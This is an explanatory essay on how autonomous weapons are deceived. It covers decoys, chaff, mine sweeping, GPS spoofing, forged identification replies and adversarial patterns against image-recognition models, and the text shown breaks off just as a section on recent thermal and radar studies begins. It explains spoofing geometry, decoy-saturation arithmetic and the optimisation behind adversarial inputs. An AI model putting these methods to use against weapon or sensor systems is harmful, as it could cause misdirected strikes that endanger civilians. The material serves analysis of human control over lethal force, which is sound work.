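# Deceiving autonomous weapons, and human control over lethal force

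## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what it means to deceive one

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Such weapons need not be new or sophisticated. A landmine qualifies, and so does the Israeli Harpy, a munition that from the early 1990s could detect an enemy radar's emissions and destroy the radar. More recent examples use more computing. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition (a small aircraft that waits over an area and then dives on a target). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* repeats reports that the V2U can find, choose and attack targets even where its operators have no radio link to it.

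Deception in war is much older than autonomous weapons. In 1944 the US Army fielded a unit of about 1,100 men who used inflatable tanks, recorded sound and false radio traffic to convince German officers that they were much larger formations. When an autonomous weapon attacks, there may be no officer to deceive, only a sensor and a stored description of a target, so an adversary has to mislead the weapon through those.

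### From sensor to weapon release

Such a weapon attacks in four steps. In sensing, an instrument takes a measurement, such as a radar echo or a heat image. In recognition, software compares the measurement with stored descriptions and assigns it to a class, for example "anti-ship missile". In selection, the weapon chooses one of the recognised objects to attack. In weapon release, it commits the force by firing, dropping a munition or making a final dive.

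Armed forces often divide the sequence more finely, into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use that list to point out that a weapon may be autonomous in some steps and not in others. Software that tracks a vehicle a person has already identified raises far fewer worries than software that finds the vehicle itself. The definition depends on selecting and attacking targets, so a weapon that only steers itself does not qualify. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, named selection and attack the "critical functions", and ICRC (2016) counted searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selection.

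A person can be involved at different points in this sequence. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack after target selection and before release. With a human on the loop, the weapon carries out every step itself unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an individual attack after activation, though a person still chose when and where to activate the weapon.

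A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its operator studies the video, chooses the target and fires. Software that only recommends targets falls outside it too. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two Israeli systems of this sort. Lavender gives people a risk score based on their phone and message records, social media connections and changes of address, and Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to strike. Israel maintains that a person must approve any destructive action.

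The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disputes that separation. Its *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The argument has some force for deception, since a false signal can corrupt a recommendation as readily as it can misdirect a munition. But a person has to approve a recommendation before it becomes an attack, and the usual distinction between such software and a weapon reflects that step.

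### Two definitions and one gun

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons has defined autonomous weapons since 2012. The current wording, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. The 2012 text had "human operator". The 2023 text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, so the change makes little difference.

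The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It adds that the weapon applies force when information from its sensors matches a general description of a target, so the user cannot determine in advance exactly who or what it will hit, or when or where.

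The American and ICRC definitions differ on borderline cases. American policy has a separate class of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a hard case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered to find cover. The American text leaves unclear whether the swarm may then search for single tanks and still count as semi-autonomous. Under the ICRC's wording, the swarm looks autonomous as soon as it begins to search, because a general description of a tank now determines which vehicle it hits. The difference matters to an adversary because a dummy tank in the search area is much more likely to fool a weapon that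 matches descriptions than one that stays locked on a vehicle a person picked out.

Lundgren and Wood object that both definitions are too broad. Read literally, they cover landmines, missile interceptors and even a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them propaganda. Some governments have used much narrower definitions. Britain until recently reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which allowed it to state that it had no such weapons and planned none. Lundgren and Wood keep the broad wording as a base and let users add the detail a given debate needs. The government experts who meet in Geneva agreed on a similar characterisation in 2026. The breadth is useful for studying deception, because mines and missile interceptors react to forged readings in the same basic way as a drone with a trained recognition model, and these older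 weapons have a longer record.

The same hardware can be an autonomous weapon in one mode and not in another. Take a ship's close-in gun, a fast-firing, radar-directed last defence against incoming missiles. Suppose its crew sets it so that the radar tracks an object and the computer proposes it as a target, but the gun doesn't fire until an operator presses a key. A human is in the loop, and the gun is not an autonomous weapon. If the crew then switches it to fire automatically at anything with the right speed and course, while the operator watches, ready to stop it, the human is on the loop and the gun has become an autonomous weapon under both definitions. In this automatic mode, a forged radar echo can make the gun fire, rather than just prompt a request for the operator's approval.

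Sources disagree even on how to classify defensive weapons in automatic mode. The ICRC lists close-in guns among the weapons that a human supervises and can interrupt. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), classifies the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as weapons with the human out of the loop, because a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The two descriptions can both be true of the same gun at the same time, since the ICRC describes the control the crew has and the entry describes the control the crew could use in time.

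Rules of use can also change a weapon's class. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts a human in the loop. Wood and colleagues describe a change that nobody on the weapon's own side has to order. Some manufacturers now sell "last mile" autonomy, which completes the attack if a drone loses contact with its pilot. An enemy who jams such a drone's radio link (drowning the signal in noise) removes the person who might have noticed a deception, without falsifying anything.

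### The target profile

A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target. The ICRC mentions sensors for heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals, and gives as sample profiles the infrared or radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. A mine's profile can be as simple as a weight. *Target profiles* (2020), by the disarmament organisation Article 36, proposed basing the definition of these weapons and the rules for them on this concept, because the weapons vary widely in physical form but all match sensor readings to a profile. Because a match sets off the strike, the vehicle or the victim triggers it rather than the user, as Neil Davison, a policy adviser, explains in the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

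A commander wants to destroy enemy tanks, but sensors detect heat, outline and movement, not allegiance. The profile is therefore a measurable stand-in for the target. Let T be the set of objects that the commander means to attack and P the set of objects that match the profile. The weapon attacks members of P, so it may attack objects outside T, and it will not attack members of T that fall outside P. Both errors occur even when the enemy does nothing to cause them. In 1983, Soviet satellites detected sunlight glinting on clouds, and the computer processing their data classed it as the engines of intercontinental missiles.

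An adversary causes the same errors on purpose, either by putting something worthless into P or by taking something valuable out of it. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped electronic detectors along jungle trails. Vietnamese communist soldiers sent animals down the trails, hung bags of urine near the detectors meant to smell people, and played recordings of vehicles next to the microphones. The detectors worked as designed, but bombers attacked places where there were no guerrillas.

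A designer can reduce the number of decoys that match the profile by requiring several readings at once, such as heat, outline and speed. But each added condition also gives a real tank's crew another way to avoid a match, for example by altering the tank's heat or outline. This trade-off is mildest where the profile rests on something the target cannot do without. A radar has to transmit to work, so its crew can escape a Harpy by switching off, but then has no radar while the Harpy is nearby. (The crew can still place a cheap transmitter elsewhere for the Harpy to attack instead.) The gap between profile and target also does less harm where little else resembles the target. The ICRC observes that armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. Few harmless objects fly at a ship at the speed of a missile. The ICRC is concerned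 about uses beyond these, against people or against ordinary objects that become lawful targets only because of how someone uses them, since no general pattern of readings can show how an object is being used.

### Whether a machine can be deceived

Philosophers and psychologists usually define deception in terms of belief. One standard definition is intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. An autonomous weapon has no beliefs, so nobody can deceive it in that sense. A. Sharkey and N. Sharkey raised this difficulty in a 2021 chapter on deception and autonomous weapons, noting that military manuals describe deception as aimed at a mind, often the opposing commander's. If false signals cause a weapon to attack its own side or plunge into the sea, nobody holds a false belief about the target at that moment, because nobody is considering the target. The enemy has misled the commander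 only indirectly, in that the weapon may not have hit what the commander intended.

The Sharkeys use "deceived" as shorthand for cases in which deceptive strategies disrupt the weapon's operation, though they admit to some unease about language that makes a machine sound like a person. Biologists similarly speak of deception when harmless hoverflies carry the markings of stinging wasps, without supposing that the fly intends anything. The Sharkeys' one condition is that calling a weapon deceived does not shift responsibility for the result from the people who develop and use it to the weapon.

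The shorthand is useful but broad. The Sharkeys extend it to unintentional cases, so it covers the sunlight on the clouds, and "disrupt" on its own could include jamming, which denies information without falsifying it. A narrower definition fits hostile deception better. An adversary deceives an autonomous weapon with a false signal, which is any input arranged so that the weapon misreads what is there, where it is or whose it is. This definition doesn't require the weapon to have beliefs. A misreading is a mismatch between the software's classification and the facts, and investigators can check for one afterwards.

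Belief matters again, though, when a person is in or on the loop. The adversary then faces both a recognition program and a human being, and what misleads one may not mislead the other.

### Four results of deception

One example is an air-defence battery that has a radar, a crew, and launchers with a limited stock of interceptor missiles. The radar picks up a group of unidentified aircraft heading towards the city that the battery protects. They may be enemy bombers, cheap drones, friendly aircraft with a broken radio, or an airliner off its route. The battery's target profile combines speed, height, course, and no correct reply to a coded identification query.

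The bombers may distort their radar echo so that the software discards it as clutter, or so that the interceptors fly to an empty patch of sky. Either way, the battery misses its target. The enemy may instead send drones that imitate bombers. If the battery fires at them, it wastes its interceptors. No one need be hurt, but the launchers may be empty when the bombers come. The enemy may also make the airliner or the friendly aircraft match the profile, so that the battery attacks the wrong target. Such an unintended engagement can kill people the crew meant to protect. Lastly, the bombers may transmit a fake friendly reply. The radar detects and locates them correctly, but the software classifies them as friendly, and the battery wrongly holds its fire.

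A battery can miss bombers because it has lost track of them or has their position wrong. It can also find them but withhold its attack because a rule of restraint protects them, and that rule exists for good reason and can't simply be deleted by the battery's designers. The Sharkeys describe how a response to deception can make matters worse. If an army disguises the heat signature of its tanks as that of buses so that the other side's weapons withhold their attacks, the other side may adjust those weapons to attack anything with the signature of a bus, including real buses.

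The battery's crew can approve each launch, supervise the battery with the power to stop it, or activate it and leave it to run. In all three modes, an instruction to hold fire when in doubt will spare the airliner but also let through a bomber that sends a convincing counterfeit reply.

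## Decoys, false positions and false identities

Armed forces were deceiving enemy weapons by changing what reached the sensor long before any weapon carried a trained recognition model. This can take less effort than deceiving a person. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) reports that under NATO doctrine a deception must be believable, fit whatever else the enemy can see, and withstand the enemy's checks. To deceive an autonomous weapon, an adversary needs only a sensor reading that falls inside or outside the target profile, as required, and many weapons check very little.

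### Sweeping mines

A naval influence mine lies on the seabed and explodes when its sensors detect a ship passing above. A magnetic mine measures the changes that a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, while an acoustic mine picks up the noise of engines and propellers. Germany laid magnetic mines off Britain in the autumn of 1939. That November, British officers dismantled one that an aircraft had dropped on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, in the Thames estuary, and learned what change in the field would fire it.

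The navy could then both protect real ships and imitate them. It degaussed hulls by fitting them with electric coils that cancelled most of their magnetism, so real ships no longer matched the mines' target profile. It also sent out pairs of minesweepers that towed long floating cables and passed pulses of current through the cables and the seawater. The pulses changed the magnetic field as a large ship would, and the mines exploded well behind the sweepers. When Germany introduced acoustic mines in 1940, the sweepers added noise-makers, including mechanical hammers.

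Mine designers made the profile harder to forge. Some mines required a magnetic and an acoustic signal together, or a magnetic change in one direction and then in the other. Others had a ship counter, which made the mine ignore a set number of signatures before firing. A mine set to fire on the tenth signature can go through nine sweeps without exploding and still be live, but it also lets nine real ships pass over it safely.

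In 1944, off Normandy, Germany used mines that measured the drop in water pressure beneath a moving hull. A minesweeper can't easily imitate that drop without displacing as much water as a ship. But the drop grows roughly with the square of a ship's speed, so crews protected themselves by going slowly. Halving a ship's speed reduces the drop to about a quarter.

Modern minesweeping gear can also reproduce the magnetic and acoustic signature of a particular ship. The navy doesn't have to guess how the enemy set the mine, because any setting that would make it fire at that ship should also make it fire at the copy. This works as long as the copy includes everything the mine measures.

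### Recorded sounds

During the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped microphones and ground-vibration sensors along jungle trails. The sensors were not weapons, but they radioed their readings to aircraft overhead, which relayed them to a computer centre in Thailand. Analysts there used the order in which the sensors responded to estimate a convoy's speed and predict where it would be, and the centre passed the coordinates to bombers. At night or in cloud, the crews often bombed the coordinates without seeing anything on the ground.

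During the Vietnam War, communist soldiers played recordings of vehicles beside American microphones, because a loudspeaker can produce the same sound pressure as a truck. The Americans could guard against this by laying the sensors in strings. A real truck sets off each sensor in turn, at intervals that fit its speed, whereas a tape player sets off only the one beside it. Analysts could also listen to the sound themselves. Neither measure gave the Americans a reliable count of what they had destroyed. In 1971 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks in the previous year than the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Recordings can't explain the whole gap, because the crews also counted hits they could not confirm.

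Ukrainian forces used recorded sound to deceive human listeners near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. According to Ryan and Singer, drones dropped speakers that played Ukrainian voices behind Russian lines, and dozens of uncrewed ground vehicles then attacked where the Russians did not expect it.

### Homing missiles at Latakia

A radar-homing missile sends out pulses, times the echoes and steers towards a strong echo in the area where it expects a ship. An echo that returns after a time *t* comes from a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. Someone who sends back a copy of the pulse one microsecond late therefore makes a false object appear 150 metres further away. A cruder decoy is chaff, a cloud of metal strips cut to suit the radar's wavelength, which can return as strong an echo as a ship's hull.

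The Soviet-built Styx was a missile of this kind. In 1967 Egyptian boats fired four at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, hit her with three and sank her. Israeli engineers then had to plan against a missile they had never examined. The Jerusalem Post's *Navy* describes how Herut Tsemach, the Israeli navy's electronics specialist, tried to imagine what his Soviet counterpart would have put inside it. He proposed a device that would read the wavelength and pulse rate of the missile's radar and send back similar emissions to drown out the radar (jamming) or make it follow false echoes (spoofing). He also proposed rockets that dispensed chaff.

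The CIA (1975) described the tactics that Israeli boats then used against missiles. A receiver alerted the crew when the enemy's search radar had found them. They tracked the incoming missile on their own radar, and at 10 to 15 kilometres they fired chaff across its path and turned towards it at full speed. The boat gave a much smaller radar echo bow-on, and radar-absorbing material covered the front of its superstructure. If the chaff drew the missile aside even briefly, the missile might not find the boat again in time. As a last resort, the crew fired more chaff slightly to one side and shot at the missile with guns.

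Israeli and Syrian boats fought the first battle between missile boats off the Syrian port of Latakia on the night of 6 October 1973. Israel fired the first of its own Gabriel missiles at 23:35, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Weapon Systems* (1976). The fullest count is in Schulte's US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (1994). Syrian boats fired eight Styx missiles in the main exchange and hit nothing, which Schulte credits to chaff. On 7 October two more boats fired four from the mouth of the harbour and also missed. Schulte counts 47 Styx fired over the whole war without a hit, though he notes reports of as many as 55, and the CIA's estimate is "50 or so".

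| Styx attacks | Fired | Hits | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eilat*, 1967 | 4 | 3 | Nothing; the crew were surprised |
| Israeli fishing boat, 1970 | 4 | 0 (a near miss sank it) | No defences |
| Karachi, 1971 | 9 | 8 | Nothing; surprise, or no defences |
| Latakia, 6–7 October 1973 | 12 | 0 | Chaff and manoeuvre |
| Rest of the 1973 war | 35 | 0 | Chaff, jamming and manoeuvre |

Chaff may not account for all of the change between 1971 and 1973. The fishing boat was about a third of the size of an Israeli missile boat and had no countermeasures, yet four missiles failed to strike it directly. Schulte reads the attack as a sign that the Styx was poor against small targets. The CIA also credits the Israeli boats' manoeuvrability and blames the Arab crews, who fired at maximum range and then fled for harbour, leaving the Israelis more time to react. The record shows that the whole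 set of measures worked extremely well, but it can't show how much the false echoes contributed.

In a second battle off Latakia, on 10 October, Syrian crews used large merchant ships as another kind of decoy, keeping them between themselves and the Israelis and coming out only to fire. Of the eight Gabriel missiles the Israelis fired, five hit something, but two of those hit merchant ships. The next night, off Tartus, two more Gabriels struck a Soviet merchant ship and sank her. The merchant ships' radar echoes were real but larger than those of the boats sheltering behind them, and the missile could not tell a freighter from a warship.

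Decoys can also trick an attacker into launching missiles at false targets. Schulte reports that American forces fired six Harpoon missiles at Libyan vessels in 1986 and scored three hits, and that "phantom targets" created by the Libyans probably caused the misses.

### The loss of the *Atlantic Conveyor*

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft each fired an Exocet missile at a British carrier group. The missiles struck the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship loaded with helicopters and stores, instead of a warship. Twelve people were killed, according to the official dispatch in The London Gazette (1982). The cargo list in Hansard (1982), the British Parliament's record, includes three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters that the landing force had been counting on.

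An Exocet flies most of the way on inertial guidance, which works out position by measuring the missile's own movements, and switches on its radar only near the end. According to Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, this happens about five miles from the ship's expected position, with the missile travelling at about ten miles a minute. The pilot chooses a ship, but for roughly the last half-minute the missile's radar determines which ship it hits, so during that time the missile has much the same weakness as a weapon that selects its own targets.

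The frigate HMS *Ambuscade* fired chaff as the missiles approached. The government said in Hansard (1983) that the missiles failed to lock on to a warship and instead locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, "at the edge of their search area". Brooks, who had served as an officer on the ship, thinks they locked briefly on to the chaff, flew out of the far side and searched again. The *Atlantic Conveyor* had no chaff launchers because there had been no time to fit any. Soviet analysts also linked the chaff to its loss, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Soviet Military Science and Falklands Conflict* (1986). They concluded that chaff saved the carrier HMS *Hermes* but caused the loss of the container ship four miles away, so every ship needs its own defences.

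Sources disagree about which ship the pilots had aimed at. According to a secret briefing for the prime minister, chaff lured the missiles away from *Ambuscade*, while Brooks argues that *Hermes* was the more likely target. He also found in the official inquiry's report that *Hermes* had ordered the *Atlantic Conveyor* onto a course that exposed her side, although the agreed plan was to point her stern at the missiles, which would give a smaller radar echo. He suspects that the signal was garbled, so that a turn *of* 40 degrees became a turn *to* 040 degrees. This explanation fits the geometry, but Brooks has no record of what the sender meant. In December 1982 the government denied stationing the *Atlantic Conveyor* there to give the enemy more large targets (Hansard, 1982).

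Another deception happened in the same few minutes, this time by accident. The carrier HMS *Invincible* launched six anti-aircraft missiles, and Brooks thinks it probably fired them at the chaff that *Hermes* had just released.

These events complicate the best-known statistics on decoys. Schulte found that anti-ship missiles fired up to the early 1990s hit defenceless targets 91 percent of the time and defended ones 26 percent. He concluded that decoys, jamming or similar measures defeated every salvo when an alert crew used them. However, the same two Exocets appear twice in his data, as two misses against *Ambuscade* and as two hits on the *Atlantic Conveyor*. The chaff protected the ship that fired it, but for a fleet, or for a harbour full of merchant ships, the useful number is how many missiles hit anything. Who is legally responsible for such a diversion is a separate question.

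Missile designers responded with seekers that search a smaller area and analyse echoes in more detail. A chaff cloud slows quickly and drifts with the wind, so a radar that measures speed can often distinguish it from a moving ship. Some missiles can also steer towards the source of jamming. Navies in turn built decoys that behave more like ships. Nulka, an Australian-designed rocket, hovers and moves slowly away from the ship that launched it while transmitting a signal that resembles a ship's radar echo.

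### False positions

A weapon can also go wrong because it has a false reading of its own location. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its three coordinates and the error of its own clock from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. These signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammer covers them with noise, so the receiver reports no position and the weapon falls back on other instruments, typically inertial guidance, whose error grows with time. A spoofer transmits counterfeit signals with altered timing, so the receiver continues to report a position, but an incorrect one.

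The weapon's autopilot turns the false position into a real movement. Suppose the spoofer shifts the reported position by a displacement *d*:

reported position = true position + *d*

The autopilot steers until the reported position equals the target's coordinates. The weapon's true position is then the target's coordinates minus *d*, the error in the reported position. If the receiver places a drone two kilometres too far east, the drone ends its flight two kilometres west of its target. A spoofer can in principle choose the direction of the miss, whereas jamming makes a weapon less accurate in a direction nobody controls. Spoofing could therefore send a weapon into something the spoofer wants hit, or into something nobody considered.

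In June 2012 a team led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin sent counterfeit GPS signals to a small helicopter drone hovering at White Sands, New Mexico. The false signals indicated that the drone was climbing, so its autopilot took it down, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground. The drone relied on the open civilian signal, which anyone can copy. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that an adversary cannot generate without the key, though an adversary may still record them and rebroadcast them with a delay. Antennas with several elements can suppress signals from the direction of a ground transmitter, and Russia fits such antennas to its attack drones. A receiver can also check satellite navigation against other instruments.

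Evidence from wars is less clear. Iran claimed to have spoofed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that it captured in 2011, while American officials blamed a malfunction. On one night in November 2024, Ukraine's air force reported 188 Russian drones, of which about 95 disappeared from its tracking and five flew on to Belarus, Russia's ally. Ukraine says it uses spoofing against such drones, and Russia had no obvious reason to send them to Belarus. But they could also have drifted there after losing their satellite signal, without following a false one.

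In September 2025, about twenty drones entered Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine. The chief of Belarus's general staff said that electronic warfare had sent drones off course, but Poland's government called the incursion deliberate. A flight path alone can't show whether an incursion was deliberate, because a spoofed drone and a drone programmed to cross a border may fly the same route. Investigators also need the wreckage, the stored route and the receiver's log.

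### False identities

Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge, a system called identification friend or foe. A counterfeit reply can make an air-defence battery hold its fire. The challenge can also be faked. In the Second World War, British night fighters carried a device called Perfectos, which sent German identification sets a challenge they accepted as real. The sets' replies gave away the positions of the German aircraft. A German crew could prevent this by switching the set off, but then lost its protection from German guns.

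Modern systems use cryptography. The battery sends a number it has not used before, and the transponder combines it with a secret key to compute the reply. An enemy who stole the key could answer any challenge, but one who only recorded an exchange could not reuse the reply, because the next challenge needs a different one. If the reply is 20 bits long, a random guess succeeds about once in a million attempts. An enemy could in principle relay the challenge to a genuine friendly aircraft and pass its answer back. The detour adds about one microsecond for every 300 metres of extra path, so a system that times replies strictly can reject most relayed ones.

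Cryptographic identification can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but not that it is hostile. An airliner has no military key, and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder sends no reply, so a missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If a battery's rules treat a missing reply as hostile, an enemy could cause an unintended engagement by jamming replies, without forging an identity.

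Civilian ships identify themselves through the Automatic Identification System, which broadcasts their name, position and course without encryption. Receivers generally accept these broadcasts without verifying them. In June 2021 the system showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. No weapon acted on the false tracks, but one that used such broadcasts to classify ships as friendly, enemy or neutral would have had the wrong positions and misleading information about what the ships were doing.

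### Decoys in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has combined these methods, in much larger numbers and at lower prices. Both armies place dummy guns, vehicles and radars where the enemy will see them. In 2022 Ukrainian officials claimed that wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Both sides' counts deserve caution, because the owner of a dummy has reason to advertise its success and an attacker who destroys one may mistake it for a real launcher. American officials said at the time that Russia had claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than the United States had sent.

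A dummy vehicle needs to resemble a real one only in the ways that the enemy's sensors can detect. Painted plywood may be enough against a daylight camera on a high-flying drone. Against a thermal camera the dummy also needs a source of heat, and against radar it needs metal reflectors. A human analyst may recognize a dummy if its crew leaves it in one place with no vehicle tracks around it, but a weapon that matches only outline and heat probably would not.

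Russia mixes decoy drones into its long-range attacks. A common decoy, the Gerbera, is made of foam and plywood and resembles the heavier Shahed attack drone. Some Gerberas carry a lens-shaped reflector that makes their radar echo far larger. Estimates of the share of decoys have varied widely, and some from late 2024 put it above half. Defenders can't safely ignore the smaller Gerbera, because it may be armed. In August 2025 Lithuanian authorities reported finding about two kilograms of explosive on one that had crashed at a military training area.

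The advantage to the attacker is easy to calculate. Suppose *N* attack drones arrive with *D* decoys, the defender can't tell them apart, and *M* interceptors each destroy one object chosen at random. If *M* is smaller than the total, the expected number of attack drones that get through is:

*N* × (1 − *M* / (*N* + *D*))

With 40 attack drones, 60 decoys and 80 interceptors, eight attack drones get through. Without the decoys, the defender would have stopped all 40 and kept 40 interceptors. In practice, interceptors sometimes miss and crews learn to recognise some decoys. The formula still shows why Ukraine has worked on making each shot cheaper, using small interceptor drones and truck-mounted machine guns. A defender with enough cheap shots can fire at everything and has less need to tell decoys from attack drones.

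Published totals don't show how well either side's deception works. Ukraine's air force reported 728 drones, including decoys, on the night of 8–9 July 2025, and 810 drones and decoys in an attack in early September. Of the 728, it claimed to have shot down 296 and said another 415 had vanished from radar or fallen to electronic warfare. These are claims by a party to the war, and the group of 415 is especially hard to interpret. It may include drones that followed false navigation signals, drones that lost their signal and crashed, and decoys that ran out of fuel, so counting all 415 as successes for spoofing would be badly wrong.

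Jamming has also changed the small drones that both armies fly at the front. A pilot steers the drone by video, and the link often fails near the target, where the jamming is strongest and the drone is low. Manufacturers sell "last mile" modules that lock on to the target and keep steering if the link fails. The pilot marks an object on the screen, and the software stores its appearance, finds the same pattern in each new frame and steers towards it. In July 2025 Auterion, an American-German company, said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits with this ability to Ukraine by the end of the year.

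A drone with such a module is not an autonomous weapon so long as a person picks the object. A dummy must therefore deceive the pilot. If it does, the module keeps steering the drone toward it, even if the dummy becomes obvious at close range after the link is lost. Smoke, or a similar vehicle crossing the picture, can also shift the lock to something the pilot did not choose. The V2U reportedly finds its own targets, so a dummy has to deceive only the drone's software. That software may also be vulnerable to forgeries that would not deceive a pilot, such as patterns designed to make a trained recognition model misidentify objects.

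## Inputs designed to mislead image-recognition models

An adversarial input is an image, object or emission designed, usually by computation, to make a trained recognition model give a wrong answer. Unlike a decoy such as a wooden rocket launcher, which works because it resembles a real one, an adversarial input need not resemble anything. To a person, for example, it may look like no more than a garish poster on the roof of a car.

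### How a model turns an image into scores

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture 256 pixels square has 196,608 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A neural network, the usual kind of image-recognition model, multiplies these numbers by stored weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through further layers that do much the same. The last layer produces one score for each class, such as "tank", "truck" or "bus". A standard formula converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, and the class with the highest percentage is the model's answer.

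The weights come from training, in which engineers feed the network thousands of labelled images. A program measures the network's error on each image and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The training includes no definition of a tank, so the network relies on whatever combinations of pixel values separated tanks from trucks in the training images. Some of these combinations would mean nothing to a person.

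A classifier only labels what is in a picture, so a weapon that searches a landscape needs a detector, which also locates the objects. A typical detector draws boxes on the image and gives each one an objectness score, roughly the estimated probability that the box contains something. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold. An adversary can therefore hide a car by pushing its score below that threshold, without having to make the car look like something else.

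### Why a small change can alter the answer

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google gave a simple explanation of why tiny changes can have large effects. A very crude model might multiply each of the 196,608 numbers in a picture by a weight and add up the results. A positive total means "tank" and a negative one means "truck". In this example, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. The total for one picture is +1, which the standard formula converts into 73 percent for "tank".

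An attacker could now change every number in the picture by 0.01, which most people would not notice, always in the direction that lowers the total. Each change would lower the total by only 0.00001, but together they would lower it by almost 2, to about −1, and "tank" would get about 27 percent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.004. A model that copes well with ordinary noise can therefore still fail when someone designs the noise to mislead it.

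Real networks are more complicated than this, but over small changes they behave roughly like a simple sum. The attacker can find the right direction for each pixel with the same calculation that engineers use in training. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, give the standard formulation:

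maximise *L*( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *y* ) over all *δ* in Δ

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is its correct label, and *δ* is the list of numbers the attacker adds to the pixel values. The model is *f*, so *f*(*x* + *δ*) is the set of scores it gives the altered image. *L* is the loss, the same measure of error as in training, which is close to zero when the correct label gets a high score and large when it does not. Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, and the attacker looks for the one that makes the model most wrong.

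The attacker's practical options depend on Δ. Someone who can edit the image file might change every pixel so slightly that the picture looks the same. But an enemy rarely has access to the files inside a missile's seeker. A printed patch can change the pixels inside one small area to any value, but must leave the rest of the picture as it is. The patch is conspicuous, though that may not matter if no person is looking.

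An attack using the formula succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. To produce a specific wrong label, an attacker instead minimises the loss for that label. Any wrong label is enough to hide a tank, but the attacker needs a specific one to make a tank register as an ambulance, so that a weapon holds its fire, or to make a bus register as a tank. Specific errors are generally harder to produce.

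### From the image file to printed patterns and shaped objects

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, took their title from an early digital experiment in which a network labelled slightly altered pictures of school buses as ostriches. They warn that such errors could be catastrophic in war, because the law protects a school bus in normal use. (The ostrich error itself would spare the bus. The danger is that a bus might register as a military vehicle instead.)

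Changes of this kind were at first less effective outside the computer. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, report that one team printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that they had lost some of their effect. Another team confirmed that the images became less effective when the camera's angle and distance changed.

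Athalye and colleagues found a way round this in 2017, which they called expectation over transformation. They changed the quantity that the computer maximises:

maximise the average of *L*( *f*(*t*(*x* + *δ*)), *y* ) over many random *t*

Each *t* is a simulated change in viewing conditions, such as a rotation, a greater distance or dimmer light. The computer searches for a pattern that causes a large error on average over these views, even if other patterns would cause larger errors in individual views. Designers of printed patterns usually also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce and fine detail that a distant camera would blur.

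Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from many angles. In the same year, Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign that made a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. A later experiment, cited by Amoroso and colleagues, got a similar result by shining a cheap projector at the sign. These demonstrations showed that physical attacks were possible, but the turtle and the stickered sign are about nine years old. The researchers also attacked classifiers, with the object fairly close to the camera. A detector that searches a wide scene from the air is generally harder to attack.

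### Recent tests on thermal, aerial and radar images

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 used inputs closer to what a weapon's sensors would record. In all three, the attacker had complete knowledge of the model, which is the most favourable case for an attack.

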